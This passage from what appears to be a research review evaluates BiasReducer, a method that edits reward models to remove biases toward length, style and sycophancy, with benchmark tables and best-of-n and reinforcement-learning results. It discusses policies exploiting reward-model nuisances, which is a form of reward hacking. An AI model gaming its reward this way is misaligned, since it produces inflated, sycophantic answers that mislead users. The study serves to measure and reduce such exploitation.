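At λ = 1, the score no longer covaries with the attribute's reading on the source data, which is the condition PRISM's penalty is meant to produce. At λ = 2, the covariance has its original size but the opposite sign. For each attribute, the program picks the λ that changes scores most without lowering accuracy on held-out source pairs by more than two points. Given a new data set, it ranks the attributes by their influence on the scores there and applies up to four edits. It uses the new answers but not the labels that mark the better ones.

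Both baselines fine-tune the released reward models, one with RRM's procedure of placing answers under the wrong prompts and the other on counterfactual pairs built around the same seven attributes. The table gives average accuracy over the five reward models.

| Method | RM-Bench-Hard | Arena-StyleConflict | JudgeBiasBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original reward model | 52.5% | 32.8% | 67.0% |
| RRM-based fine-tuning | 56.8% | 37.6% | 71.6% |
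| Fine-tuning on counterfactual pairs | 54.5% | 37.0% | 70.5% |
| BiasReducer, one edit | 58.7% | 48.5% | 73.0% |
| BiasReducer, up to four edits | 60.8% | 50.8% | 73.9% |

On RM-Bench-Hard, the average gains are 4.2 points for the RRM-based baseline, 2.0 for the counterfactual pairs and 8.3 for BiasReducer with several edits. Fine-tuning sometimes lowered accuracy. On the reward model InternLM2-7B, the counterfactual pairs lowered accuracy on RM-Bench-Hard from 58.3% to 57.4%. On Arena-StyleConflict, both kinds of fine-tuning lowered the same model's accuracy from 50.7%, to 48.9% and 48.2%, while the edits raised it to 69.6%. On JudgeBiasBench, though, the RRM-based baseline beat the edits on two of the five models.

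Liu and colleagues ran the baselines themselves and had to adapt RRM, which normally trains a reward model from a base language model. BiasReducer also adjusts to the answers in each benchmark, which the baselines can't do. With one fixed edit chosen on the source data instead, the gains were 6.6, 10.1 and 1.0 points. That still beats the RRM-based baseline on the first two benchmarks but not on the third, where that baseline gained 4.6 points.

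Strong edits have an advantage on these benchmarks. Arena-StyleConflict contains only pairs in which people preferred the shorter answer, which never has more formatting than the other. A reward model that always chose the shorter answer would score 100%. In RM-Bench-Hard, the better answer always has the plainer style. A high score on either may mean that an edit removed a bias or that it reversed one. For one reward model on Arena-StyleConflict, the program edited length with λ = 1.5, past the point of zero covariance. The two-point limit on lost accuracy keeps such reversals from going far on ordinary data, but a test with conflicts in both directions would be more informative.

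### BiasReducer under selection and training

Liu and colleagues then optimized against the edited rewards of one of the five reward models, Mistral-7B. The edits had helped it more than any other model on two of the three benchmarks, so the results may be better than they would be for the other models. Claude Sonnet 5 rated answer quality from 1 to 10, with instructions not to reward length or style, and separately marked answers that were longer than the request warranted. Each cell gives the result with the original reward, then with up to four edits.

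| Policy | Answers sampled | Quality | Unnecessarily long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 16 | 4.84, 4.97 | 65%, 55% |
| Qwen3-4B | 64 | 4.82, 4.85 | 64%, 55% |
| Qwen3-4B | 256 | 4.96, 4.97 | 65%, 59% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 16 | 4.16, 4.39 | 70%, 57% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 64 | 4.54, 4.58 | 72%, 57% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 256 | 4.43, 4.49 | 74%, 62% |

The edits reduced unnecessary length at every level of selection. The edited reward's lead in quality shrank as selection became stronger, from 0.13 to 0.01 with one policy and from 0.23 to 0.06 with the other. Overlong answers also became more common under the edited reward between 16 and 256 samples. The best-of-100 calculation predicts such a rise when an edit leaves some weight on the nuisance.

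The researchers also trained both policies by reinforcement learning for 80 rounds and tested them on 100 new prompts.

| Policy | Training reward | Quality | Unnecessarily long | Sycophantic | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None | 4.24 | 53% | 6% | 274 |
| Qwen3-4B | Original | 4.29 | 74% | 8% | 331 |
| Qwen3-4B | Edited | 4.53 | 58% | 4% | 285 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | None | 3.85 | 66% | 6% | 301 |
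| Llama-3.2-3B | Original | 4.02 | 70% | 11% | 318 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Edited | 4.01 | 55% | 3% | 291 |

Training on the original reward made Qwen3-4B's answers a fifth longer and hardly better. The edited reward prevented most of that growth and improved quality a little. Llama's answers were equally good under both rewards, but shorter and less sycophantic under the edited one. The sycophancy rates, 11% and 3%, are rough because they come from 100 prompts and differ by eight answers.

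The judge rated overall quality and the attributes that the edits target. If the policies had found some other error in the edited reward, only the quality rating could have revealed it, and that rating didn't fall. But 80 rounds is a short run, and the results come only from the end of training, so they can't show whether quality had already peaked.

### Comparisons that are missing

Liu and colleagues compared BiasReducer with fine-tuning only on accuracy over fixed pairs. In the selection and training experiments, they compared the edited reward model only with the original. Their results therefore don't show whether a reward model fine-tuned with RRM's procedure would have held up better than an edited one when a policy was optimized against it.

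Other papers test several methods under optimization, but each covers a different set. Srivastava and colleagues compared Crome with RRM, the RRM paper compared RRM with ODIN, and Yang and colleagues compared CausalRM with several other methods. BiasReducer's tests leave out Crome, CausalRM, PRISM and the MMD penalty, so its lead over RRM doesn't show how it compares with them.

The most demanding test in this literature is probably Ovinnikov and colleagues' retraining of robot policies on frozen rewards, but the only alternative to the IRM penalty it included was Lipschitz smoothing. None of the studies described here compares IRM, contrasting pairs and a penalty on named attributes using the same preference data. Nor does any compare these methods with an equal budget spent on broader data, which is the comparison needed to resolve the dispute between invariance objectives and broader data.

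Gao and colleagues' setup would make such a test practical. A gold model would label the pairs, and the experimenter would add a known bias to some of the labels, such as a preference for longer responses. Each method would use the same pairs, base model and number of tuning runs. The experimenter would then gradually raise the optimization pressure and record where the gold reward peaks for each method and how steeply it falls afterwards.
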